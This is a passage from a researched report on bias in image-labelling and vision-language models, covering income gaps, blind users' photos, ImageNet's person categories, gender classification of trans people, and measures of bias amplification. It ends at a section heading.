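The extra data did help the medium-sized model recognize where a Dollar Street picture came from. Given a few examples from each place, it was right 41.7% of the time after training on 100 billion pairs, compared with 35.9% after training on 10 billion. But it did not get better at naming the objects in the poorest homes.

A likely reason is that collecting more data from the same web keeps the languages in the same proportions. English made up 35.4% of the 100 billion pairs, Hindi 0.27%, Swahili 0.05% and Telugu 0.04%. Seven such languages together made up 0.8%. That was more than 800 million pairs, but their share of the training data was no larger than in the smaller samples. When Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven to 1% of the data, results improved for those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, but got slightly worse for the widely used languages.

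A common way to filter image-caption pairs for quality is to have CLIP score how well each caption fits its image and discard the low scorers. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion pairs filtered this way with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. The filtered data gave better results on benchmarks such as ImageNet but worse results on cultural diversity. CLIP may well give low scores to objects that were rare in its training data, in which case the filter would remove the pictures a later model most needs. But a filter the researchers trained on their own multilingual data had a similar effect, so gaps in CLIP's training data are not the whole cause.

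Newer models have not obviously changed the pattern. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar images and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models that scored best by this method were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more on richer homes. The photographs came from households with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest homes, where Google's models did worst.

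All of Google's income results come from CLIP-style models, and the GPT and Gemini models that are replacing older labelling services could behave differently. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested how well models including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could guess where photographs were taken. They were almost perfect in North America, Russia and Australia, but there were pronounced gaps between regions. This is only an indirect hint about how well they label objects, because a model that can't tell where a kitchen is may still recognise the stove in it.

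### Labels that fit one kind of household

Some of the income gap comes from the test's labels. Dollar Street labels its pictures by purpose, so a straw mat appears under "bed" if someone sleeps on it, and a clay pot for keeping food cool appears under "refrigerator". A model that identifies the mat as a mat gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to name the object in each of the collection's 38,479 images and found that on average 38% did not match their label. One picture from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal.

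The size of the gap also depends on how a test counts errors. DeVries and colleagues counted a result as correct if people judged that any of five labels matched, and found a difference of about 10%. Google's researchers automatically scored the model's choice among fixed categories and found a gap of around 30 points. Because the methods differ, the two figures aren't evidence that systems have become worse for poor households.

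Nwatu and colleagues replaced the 270 labels with descriptions of use, such as an object that provides a place to sleep. They had CLIP retrieve the best-matching pictures for each description and measured its recall, the share of correct pictures it found. The recall gap between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer Google model, it narrowed by 11.

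However, overall recall fell. When asked for objects that clean dishes, CLIP returned crockery and cutlery. So the gap may have narrowed partly because recall fell for richer homes. Prompts that combined an object's name with its use, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", did better, raising recall markedly for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones.

Better wording can't help when a dataset has no label for an object. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled collection, including the calabash and the earthen pot, and looked for them in the label lists of seven well-known datasets. Open Images, with almost 20,000 labels, had labels for 61 of them, ImageNet for 8 and GeoDE for none. None of the seven datasets had a label for 34 of the objects, although some may appear under a synonym. GeoDE's regional gaps may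 be so small partly because it lacks such objects. It tests whether a model recognises a common object photographed in Africa, but not objects that are common only there.

### Photographs that blind people take

Blind people use image-labelling systems to find out what is in front of them, and they can't check the picture before sending it. Their photographs are more often blurred, dark or tilted than the web photographs used to train these systems.

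Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections from assistive apps. VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 images from a service with more than 11,000 blind or low-vision users. ORBIT has 3,822 videos of 486 objects, which 67 blind or low-vision people filmed on their phones. On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on these collections than on two standard collections from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across the 25 versions.

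The four collections contain different objects, so some of the 15 points may arise because some objects are harder to recognize. To separate the causes, the researchers estimated how much each flaw in a photograph lowered the chance of a correct answer, with everything else held equal. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Flaw | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark or too bright | 23 | 8 |
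| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Rotated view | 9 | 8 |
| Object partly hidden | 9 | 14 |

The estimates differ considerably between collections but are all in the same direction, and the losses add up when a photograph has several flaws. Training on a larger dataset did not reliably prevent these losses.

The wording of prompts also reduced accuracy. Blind people often describe things by touch, so they may ask for the "plastic cup" where a sighted person would ask for the yellow one. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when a prompt gave an object's colour than when it gave the material. In three large training sets, captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

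### Canes, Braille devices and the people who use them

A model can fail to recognise an object even in a sharp, well-lit photograph if its training data rarely includes that object. Massiceti and colleagues sorted the objects in the ORBIT dataset into 431 that anyone might own and 55 that help blind people, such as guide canes, Braille note-takers and sensors that beep when a cup is full. CLIP models had to pick the right object from 20 candidates, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. When the object appeared alone, the models recognised 58.9% of the ordinary objects and 41.8% of the assistive ones. The gap was wider when the object appeared among other household items, which is closer to daily use, with the models recognising 50.9% of the ordinary objects and 25.8% of the assistive ones.

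Scarcity in the training data is a plausible cause. Captions in the three training sets mentioned the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than the ordinary ones, after the researchers corrected for the number of synonyms they searched for. The largest set had about 71,000 mentions of assistive objects in 2.3 billion captions. As with household income, larger training sets raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap about the same.

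Giving the models five well-chosen pictures of each object helped far more, raising accuracy for objects shown alone to 86.2% for the assistive ones and 88.3% for the ordinary ones. In cluttered scenes a gap of 14.6 points remained, and even 40 pictures did not remove it. Models originally trained on fewer than 100 million pairs kept a gap nine to ten times as large as those trained on more than a billion.

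Products built on CLIP can have the same weakness. In a small trial with ten objects of each kind, OWL-ViT, a model that locates objects in images, found six of the ordinary objects in all nine of their test images but only three of the assistive ones. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, drew the requested object correctly in 74 of 80 images for the ordinary objects and 18 of 80 for the assistive ones. It drew walking sticks when asked for a guide cane.

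These results concern equipment. They do not show whether a system returns "person" as reliably for someone in a wheelchair or with a guide dog as for anyone else, or whether its labels reduce the person to the equipment. Massiceti and colleagues noted in 2023 that research on demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of disabled people had looked only at text. Failing to recognise a cane is a form of what Katzman and colleagues call erasing, but separate tests are needed to show how that failure affects the description of the person holding the cane.

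### Religious dress

Evidence on religious dress is even thinner and consists largely of single examples. Some of the clearest are in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025). In that study, small open models picked an occupation or role for a person in a photograph and explained the choice. One version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose "criminal" for someone in a turban, which it linked to "certain criminal subcultures or gangs". Another output was "farmer", also based on a turban. Google's Gemma 3 suggested social worker, teacher and homemaker for a person in a hijab, and LLaVA chose "homemaker" for a woman in a green headscarf.

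Such outputs show that the association can occur, but not how often it does or whether the same person would have received a different label without the turban or scarf. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

*VLBiasBench* (2024), a broader test of vision-language models, covers religion, among other categories, and its examples include descriptions of men in turbans. It scores open-ended descriptions using measures such as how positive or negative the wording is. That would detect a description that calls someone a thief, but not one that leaves the person out.

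*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of what people wear. It compared how often models attached harmful labels to people with and without eight kinds of adornment, including glasses, make-up, face masks and hair covers. Masks greatly reduced the rate, and eyewear, beards and moustaches also lowered it, perhaps because the models rely on the features these hide. A niqab, which covers most of the face, might have a similar effect, but that is a guess. The "hair cover" category is too broad to isolate the effect of religious dress.

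A direct test would be to photograph the same people in the same place with and without a headscarf or turban, then compare how often a system detects a face, returns the label "person" or guesses an occupation. Suitable images are scarce. A 2022 review, *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, lists the most suitable face datasets with labels for head coverings. One has 143 people and labels for hats and scarves, and another has 30,000 images and a label for "hat".

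One dataset of veiled faces contains 2,100 images of 150 people. *Deep learning for identification and face, gender, expression recognition under constraints* (2021) presents it as a way to identify people without asking them to uncover their faces, and names Muslim women in niqab and "veiled-terrorists" among those to identify.

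## Categories and annotators: when the labels themselves are flawed

A company could collect equal numbers of sharp, well-lit photographs of every group and still train a biased system, because the system also learns to reproduce the labels. For example, a hypothetical dataset might contain 5,000 photographs of men speaking in meetings and 5,000 of women doing the same. The men and women behave the same way, but annotators label 10% of the men and 20% of the women "bossy".

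If a network can tell men from women but can't tell which women received the label, its best option is to give all the women the same score, s. It pays a penalty of −log(s) for each woman with the label and −log(1 − s) for each woman without it. If a share q of the women have the label, the average penalty is

−[ q × log(s) + (1 − q) × log(1 − s) ]

This is lowest when s = q, so training pushes the score towards 0.20 for women and 0.10 for men. More photographs labelled in the same way would only bring the scores closer to these figures. The figures would also look correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

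Labels can also go wrong when someone draws up the list of categories, before any annotator sees a picture. The best-documented case is ImageNet, the public collection in which Shankar and colleagues found so few pictures from China and India.

### How ImageNet got its person categories

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges these in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. Because its compilers set out to describe the language, they included slurs and words for people's debts, beliefs and morals. In 2009 the ImageNet team dropped entries whose definitions marked them as offensive, but missed many other offensive ones. The full dataset had 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 described people.

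*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how these categories got their pictures. Software sent each term to image search engines, which at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about 10% of the results were right. More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. A picture entered ImageNet when enough workers agreed that it matched, and harder categories required more agreement.

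The workers judged whether a picture fitted a word, but nobody asked them whether the word suited any picture. Suppose a search for "philanthropist" returns 1,000 portraits, and workers, who can't tell from a portrait whether someone is a philanthropist, say yes 30% of the time. If a picture needs three workers in a row to say yes, about 27 portraits get in. Requiring five workers reduces that to two or three portraits, but the category is no more meaningful.

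Annotators agree most readily on pictures that fit a shared stereotype, which is a worse problem than random guessing. Most pictures in the category "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costume, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

### ImageNet Roulette

Few people outside the field had seen these categories before September 2019, when the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to them with a website called ImageNet Roulette. They trained its model only on the person categories, as they explain in *Excavating AI* (2019). When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the site drew a box around each face and showed the model's label for it.

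Their essay also gives examples from the dataset: a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", a young woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac", and a child in sunglasses "failure". ImageNet had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

The site was almost bound to produce absurd results, because it could answer only with labels from the person categories. It showed what a model could learn from the data, but not how often commercial services returned such labels. Most research used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen took the site offline after 27 September, saying it had made its point, according to The Art Newspaper (2019).

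### What the ImageNet team removed

The ImageNet team had started its own review a year before the website attracted attention, and had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Twelve graduate students from four countries first judged only the words. They flagged terms that were always offensive, such as slurs, and terms that could offend when misapplied, such as those for religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Their instructions listed "Woman" as an example of the second group. Google dropped the same word from Cloud Vision some months later. The Art Newspaper reported 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories.

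Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining word called up a mental picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only categories that scored at least 4.

| Outcome of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

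Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second test. A word can be easy to picture but impossible to verify from a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing about a woman's appearance shows whose daughter she is.

They also found that a model can do well on a category whose labels make no sense. They trained a network on 143 of the inoffensive categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. But it reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed old artefacts instead of people, and these were easy to tell apart from photographs of gymnasts or cashiers.

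In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, count 2,674, which matches the table. They also found that 25,593 pictures from deleted categories remained under other labels, including some from "lover" that were also labelled "bosom". The surviving categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking, and "legal representative", which contained only men in business suits.

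Few developers switched to the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on the larger versions of ImageNet. Only one used the 2021 release, although 20 were newer than that release. Another 62 used the 2011 release or near-copies maintained by Google and Microsoft. Developers usually retrain such models with their own labels, so users may never see the old category names. But the network can retain what it learned from those categories, and nobody outside the companies knows how many products this has reached.

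The 80 Million Tiny Images collection also took its labels from WordNet. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had copied 53,464 nouns and automatically downloaded search results for each. In June 2020, after critics found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels, the researchers withdrew the entire collection and asked others to delete their copies. They explained that the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to recognise reliably, so even a manual check could not guarantee the removal of all offensive images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small benchmarks that researchers had drawn from the collection and labelled by hand, still remained in wide use.

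### Categories that appearance cannot settle

Removing slurs doesn't solve the harder problem that some labels describe things a photograph can't show. A clearer photograph or more training examples will help a system identify a tennis racket, but they won't help it identify a "debtor", because a person's debts appear in bank records and not in their appearance.

The same is true, though less obviously, of traits that are linked to appearance but not determined by it. Suppose that 80% of the people who look a certain way are women. A system that is given only their faces is most accurate if it always answers "woman", which is wrong for the other 20%. A larger dataset would help it estimate the 80% more precisely but would not reduce that error rate.

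Balancing the data doesn't remove this limit. IBM built Diversity in Faces, a collection of almost a million photographs, in response to criticism that its systems failed on darker-skinned people. The company aimed for an even spread of skin tones, ages and face shapes. But Crawford and Paglen point out that the gender labels allowed only male and female, and came from three crowd workers' guesses about each picture.

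Crawford and Paglen conclude that neither deleting offensive terms nor balancing the groups can repair such datasets, because any labelling of people is a political act. Luccioni and Crawford object to assigning identities from images, which they call "automated essentialism". The argument is convincing for "snob", "debtor" and "daughter", but much weaker for "swimmer", which describes something a person is visibly doing. Yang and colleagues mention safety monitoring at pools as a possible use for that label. They also wonder whether "basketball player" should be replaced with a description of a person interacting with a basketball, which would describe what the picture shows without claiming who the person is.

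### How commercial services classified trans and non-binary people

Companies have built gender into more products than any other disputed category. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial services and found that every service with a gender classifier used exactly two labels. Most used "male" and "female", while Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine".

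They then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe themselves. Each picture showed one clear face, at least three-quarters visible. The researchers ran the photographs through four services with gender classifiers and counted an answer as correct if it matched the hashtag. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
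|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

The researchers put accuracy at 0% for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary without needing a test, because no service could return a correct answer. One genderqueer user had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", but every service with a gender classifier labeled them "female".

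The confidence scores gave developers little warning. The two possible answers have scores that add up to 1, so the higher score is always at least 0.5, and a low score for "male" means a high score for "female". The system cannot indicate that neither label fits. For one photograph of a young woman beside a statue, Clarifai's gender classifier gave the two answers almost equal scores, while its general labels, which are scored separately, included both "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904.

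Google left gender out of its face analysis, but its general labels could still misgender people. Cloud Vision labelled a trans man with long hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "lady", with a score of 0.864.

Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few trans people, but they had no access to the data. People who use these hashtags are not a random sample, and some trans men may have tagged their pictures #man. The results describe the services as they were in 2019.

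Training on more photographs of trans men and women, with labels they chose themselves, would probably raise the figures in the table. Scheuerman and colleagues note that some trans people might also welcome a system that classified their gender correctly. The extra photographs would not help non-binary people unless the classifier had a third answer, and even then it would be limited by what a face can show. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that technical repairs to gender classifiers overlook the relationship between the system and its user, even though gender is a matter of self-identification.

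### Sexual orientation and belief

The most controversial attempt to read a hidden trait from faces tried to predict sexual orientation. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, two researchers at Stanford University, released the work in 2017 and published it in a psychology journal in 2018. They took 35,326 photographs from a US dating site, where users had stated whether they were looking for men or women. A network trained for face recognition turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model predicted orientation from the list. Shown one gay man and one straight man, the model picked the gay man 81% of the time, and its accuracy on the equivalent task for women was 71%. People scored 61% for men and 54% for women on the same task. With five photographs of each person, the model reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

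These figures are for pairs in which exactly one person is gay, which makes the task much easier than labelling individuals. In a sample of 1,000 men that included 70 gay men, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay. A service that labelled those 100 men "gay" would have been wrong about 53 of them and missed 23 gay men.

Wang and Kosinski linked their result to a theory that hormones before birth affect both face shape and orientation, though they acknowledged that grooming played a part. In January 2018 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell of Google and the psychologist Alexander Todorov published a reply. They had surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore make-up more often than lesbian women, and gay men wore glasses more often than straight men. They also argued that apparent differences in jaws and noses came from camera angle, because a face looks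 different when photographed from above or below. A rule that used only eyeshadow picked the lesbian woman out of a pair 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions about appearance raised this to 70%, almost as accurate as the network.

A 2019 replication by John Leuner, then at the University of Pretoria, only partly supported the reply. On new dating photographs, a similar network was right for 68% of pairs of men and 77% of pairs of women. Its predictions held up when people changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, and head angle was not correlated with orientation, so the reply's specific explanations can't fully account for the results. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%, so much of the signal must come from features like brightness and colour, which reveal little about the shape of a face.

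Dating photographs evidently contain clues to sexual orientation, but people choose these pictures to attract a particular kind of partner. The experiments don't show that passport photographs or street scenes contain the same clues.

Research on belief has followed the same pattern. In 2021 Kosinski reported that a similar method, using photographs of more than a million people, could tell liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs. The figure was 69% when both people were of the same age, gender and ethnicity. ImageNet also had categories for religious belief, including "theist" and "Zen Buddhist". Yang and colleagues considered "theist" and "agnostic" so clearly impossible to picture that they used them to catch careless raters.

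### Who counts as attractive in CelebA

Some labels have no correct answer even in principle. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to test methods for reducing bias, has 202,599 images, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Attractive". Little is known about who assigned the labels or how consistently.

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) studied which traits go with the label "Attractive". They grouped the other 39 labels into seven bundles of labels that tend to occur together, then assigned each image to the bundle it matched best. One bundle combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling. Another combines grey or receding hair, facial hair, a double chin, glasses and neckties. The table shows the percentage of each bundle's images that are labelled "Attractive", split by CelebA's label for sex.

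| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up and smiling | 74.7 | 28.4 |
| Ageing, facial hair and formal dress | 5.9 | 9.9 |

Women's chances of being labelled "Attractive" depended more heavily than men's on looking young and feminine. Between the first bundle and the second, the odds of receiving the label fell by a factor of 47 for women and 3.6 for men. Counting labels alone would make the annotators appear to favour women, who received this one more often than men in six of the seven bundles.

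The exact ratio is not very reliable, because few women have a moustache or a receding hairline. When Park and He rebuilt the bundles without the label for sex, only 255 of the 21,030 images in the ageing bundle showed women, but the direction of the result stayed the same. The women and men within a bundle may also differ in other ways, so the figures do not show that annotators would have judged two otherwise identical faces differently.

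Park and He then trained models to predict "Attractive" from the other labels. A model trained on both sexes was right 79% of the time. In separate models for each sex, signs of a heavier build lowered women's scores but left men's about the same or raised them slightly. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no problem, because the models reproduced the annotators' judgements as intended.

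### Counting faces in LAION-5B

The datasets used to train vision-language models are too large to label by hand, so researchers who want to know who appears in them use software to guess.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, did this for a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images, which developers have used to train image generators and other models. They sampled about a million web addresses from its two main parts, one captioned in English and the other in other languages. Fewer than half still led to the original image. In the 464,161 images they retrieved, a detector found 79,902 faces of usable size. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, estimated the emotion on the face.

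FairFace and DeepFace both classified most faces as belonging to people aged 20 to 39, with White people the largest group at 50% to 60%. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. Women were overrepresented among younger people and men among older ones. Adding languages other than English made the collection slightly more diverse in race and age, but even more male.

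To measure links between gender and emotion, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared how often two traits occurred together with how often they would by chance. For a positive link, the score is

Z = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (largest possible share − share expected by chance)

so 0 means no link and 1 means the strongest link possible. The score for men and anger was 0.42, and for women and happiness 0.19. As an invented illustration, suppose that 60% of faces are male and 5% look angry. By chance, 3% of all faces would be angry men, and the most there could be is 5%. A score of 0.42 puts the share at 3.84%, which means that men account for 77% of the angry faces instead of 60%.

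The researchers give a margin of error of about half a percentage point for the demographic shares, but this covers only the chance involved in drawing a sample. Mistakes by the software can be far larger. Suppose that a collection is exactly half male, and that a program mistakes 20% of women for men and 2% of men for women. It will report

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 20% = 59% male

and a balanced collection will look skewed. The gap of roughly ten points or more between FairFace and DeepFace shows that errors of this size are realistic.

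The programs are also less reliable for some groups than for others. On its own benchmark, FairFace identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White people and 75.4% of everyone else, and it puts only 60% of people in the right age group. Emo-AffectNet gets 66.4% of expressions right. The two demographic programs disagreed on whether Black women were under- or overrepresented, so the audit does not establish which is true. The link between men and anger could come partly from Emo-AffectNet, if the people who labelled its training data were quicker to see anger in men.

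Findings on which the two programs agree, such as the male majority and the shortage of older women, are more credible. But the programs may share the same errors, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge, and neither has a category for non-binary people. The audit therefore measures how the two programs classify faces, and it has to use the kind of gender labels that Scheuerman and colleagues criticised.

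Yang and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they counted the people in ImageNet. They had at least two people judge each picture instead of using automatic face detection, because a detector that missed some groups would distort the count. Human judgements are still guesses about strangers, and the researchers decided not to publish them for individual images because a wrong label could distress the person in the picture. Casual Conversations, a dataset that Luccioni and Crawford cite as a step in the right direction, uses paid participants who state their own age and gender, so annotators don't have to guess them.

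## How models learn stereotypes from what appears together in images

A model can learn stereotypes even from pictures whose labels are all accurate. If most photographs of cooking in the training data show women, the model can learn to predict cooking when a woman is present, and to predict that a person is a woman when the picture shows cooking. These correlations are spurious, since being a woman is not part of what "cooking" means, but the model learns them because they lower its average error.

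### How gender and activity become clues to each other

A hypothetical training set contains 10,000 photographs, half of women and half of men. Of the 300 that show cooking, 200 are of women and 100 are of men, so 4% of the women and 2% of the men are cooking.

The model then gets a new photograph of someone bending over a counter. The steam and a half-hidden pan are 30 times as common in pictures of cooking as in other pictures. To combine the clues, multiply the initial odds of cooking by 30:

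Woman: (4/96) × 30 = 1.25, a probability of 56%

Man: (2/98) × 30 = 0.61, a probability of 38%

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system returns "cooking" for the woman but not for the man, although the counter, steam and pan are the same.

The setting can also outweigh visual cues that suggest a man. Suppose the person has their back to the camera, and their build and short hair are 1.5 times as common among men as among women. In a random photograph from this set, the person has a 60% probability of being a man. But men are only half as common as women in the pictures of cooking, so the odds that a person cooking is a man fall to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, and "woman" becomes the better guess.

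A neural network's weighted sums can have much the same effect as this calculation, though the network doesn't carry it out explicitly. A feature that responds to long hair may add a little to the score for "cooking". A clear view of a frying pan would outweigh it, so clues like hair length matter most when a picture is ambiguous. Skin colour can act as a clue too, which may be why Cloud Vision labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun" in 2020.

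Cropping or covering the person in an image still leaves clues to their gender. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found these clues throughout scenes and concluded that removing them all is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need the same details to recognise objects.

### Bias amplification

A model that learned the correlation exactly would be as skewed as its training data. Some models are more skewed than that, which is called bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it with a bias score, the share of an activity's images that show a given gender:

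b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking / (images of women cooking + images of men cooking)

They calculated the score once from the training labels and once from a model's predictions on new images. In imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities, women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images. In the model's predictions they were 84%. The amplification is the difference:

0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points

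Zhao and colleagues averaged this difference over 212 activities, using the majority gender in each activity's training images. The average was 5 points overall and 7.2 points for activities whose training images were at least 70% one gender. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training images but only 12% in the predictions. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%. Cooking was an unusually strong case, and only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. A second model, trained to name objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, had an average amplification of 3.6 points.

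It may seem odd that a model should overshoot its own data, since it should give "woman" a score of about 0.66 when it can't make out the cook's gender. But when the system has to turn this score into a single answer, the higher score wins every time. If the model could recognise the cook's gender in half of the pictures and had to guess in the rest, the share of women in its answers would be

0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 100% = 83%

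This is close to the 84% in the study, although Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often their model was guessing.

### Activity from gender, or gender from activity

The 2017 score counts only how often two predictions occur together, so it can't show which one was wrong. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the COCO predictions, in which men were 83% of the people with keyboards, compared with 70% in the actual pictures. The model could have been adding keyboards to pictures of men, or labelling people at keyboards as men. They found that the error was in how it predicted gender. The model found keyboards in too few pictures of men (0.20% instead of 0.32%), but when a picture did contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men.

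The older score also did not account for how many men and women the collection contained. Men appeared in about 71% of the COCO pictures but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens were linked to women. Under the older score, however, ovens counted as linked to men because 56% is more than half. When the model predicted too few men beside ovens, this counted as a reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure the two directions separately:

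Activity from gender: Δ = P(predicted activity | true gender) − P(true activity | true gender)

Gender from activity: Δ = P(predicted gender | true activity) − P(true gender | true activity)

If a gender and an activity appear together less often than they would by chance, the measure reverses the sign of Δ, so a positive number always means that the model has strengthened the existing link. The final score is the average over all pairs. Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a test set are painting, and a model predicts painting for 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Δ is 0.15 for women and −0.15 for men. Reversing the sign for men gives 0.15, so the average amplification from gender to activity is 0.15. *DPA* (2024) keeps the two directions but measures each by how well a second model can predict the activity from the gender, or the gender from the activity.

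Wang and Russakovsky tested the measure by training models on COCO pictures in which they had covered the people to different degrees. The table gives the amplification in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| People in the pictures | 2017 score | Object from gender | Gender from object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Under a noisy mask | 1.4 | −0.4 | 4.3 |
| Fully covered | 1.9 | −0.5 | 4.9 |

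By the 2017 score, hiding the people made the bias worse. By the directional measure, when less of the person was visible, gender had less influence on which objects the model predicted, but the model relied more on the objects to predict gender. The difference between the two kinds of mask may be due to chance.

The two directions call for different remedies. A system that never predicts gender can't amplify bias from activity to gender. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that captions could say "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google removed these labels from Cloud Vision, which has the same effect, but it doesn't stop a person's apparent gender from influencing the other labels.

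Some amplification may also come from a poorly chosen threshold. The COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to make the overall share correct, the 2017 score fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced it only to 2.1.

Neither measure can detect a bias that a model copies exactly, such as annotators' uneven use of "bossy", because the amplification is then zero.

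### The same people on different backgrounds

Collections like COCO can't show how a system would have labelled the same person in a different setting. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) tested this in *To "See" is to Stereotype*. They used portraits of 597 people (307 self-identified women and 290 self-identified men), all in the same grey T-shirt and with a neutral expression. They pasted each person onto eight backgrounds and sent the images to the labelling services of Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft in December 2019. They also tested Google's service but dropped it from the study after Google removed its gender labels.

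A picture counted as "woman" if the service returned more feminine labels than masculine ones, and as "man" if it returned more masculine labels. Clarifai's results changed most clearly. The second column gives crowd workers' median rating of each background, from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine).

| Background | Rating | Women | Men | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 128 | 359 | 110 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 115 | 112 |
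| Baby nursery | 4 | 217 | 325 | 55 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 191 | 334 | 72 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 | 412 | 21 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 | 283 | 141 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 | 342 | 198 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 250 | 307 | 40 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 404 | 176 |

Clarifai labelled 370 of the same 597 people as women in the dress shop and 17 in the garage. The study's accuracy scores imply that in the shop it labelled about 300 of the 307 women correctly but also labelled about 70 men as women. In the garage it labelled well over 100 women as men. A stereotype can raise accuracy for people who fit it and lower it for those who don't, and Barlas and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

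The results for milder backgrounds fit the stereotypes less well. The sports bar, which crowd workers rated as masculine, produced nearly twice as many "women" as no background. Each setting also had only one photograph, so a colour or an object in that photograph could be responsible instead of the type of place.

The other services mostly returned fewer gendered labels when a background was added. Without a background, Amazon's service labelled 329 people as women and 67 as men. With the dress shop background, these numbers fell to 9 and 46, probably in part because the service returns a limited number of labels and some of them now described the shop. Amazon's labels changed more for women than for men on all eight backgrounds.

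### Members of Congress

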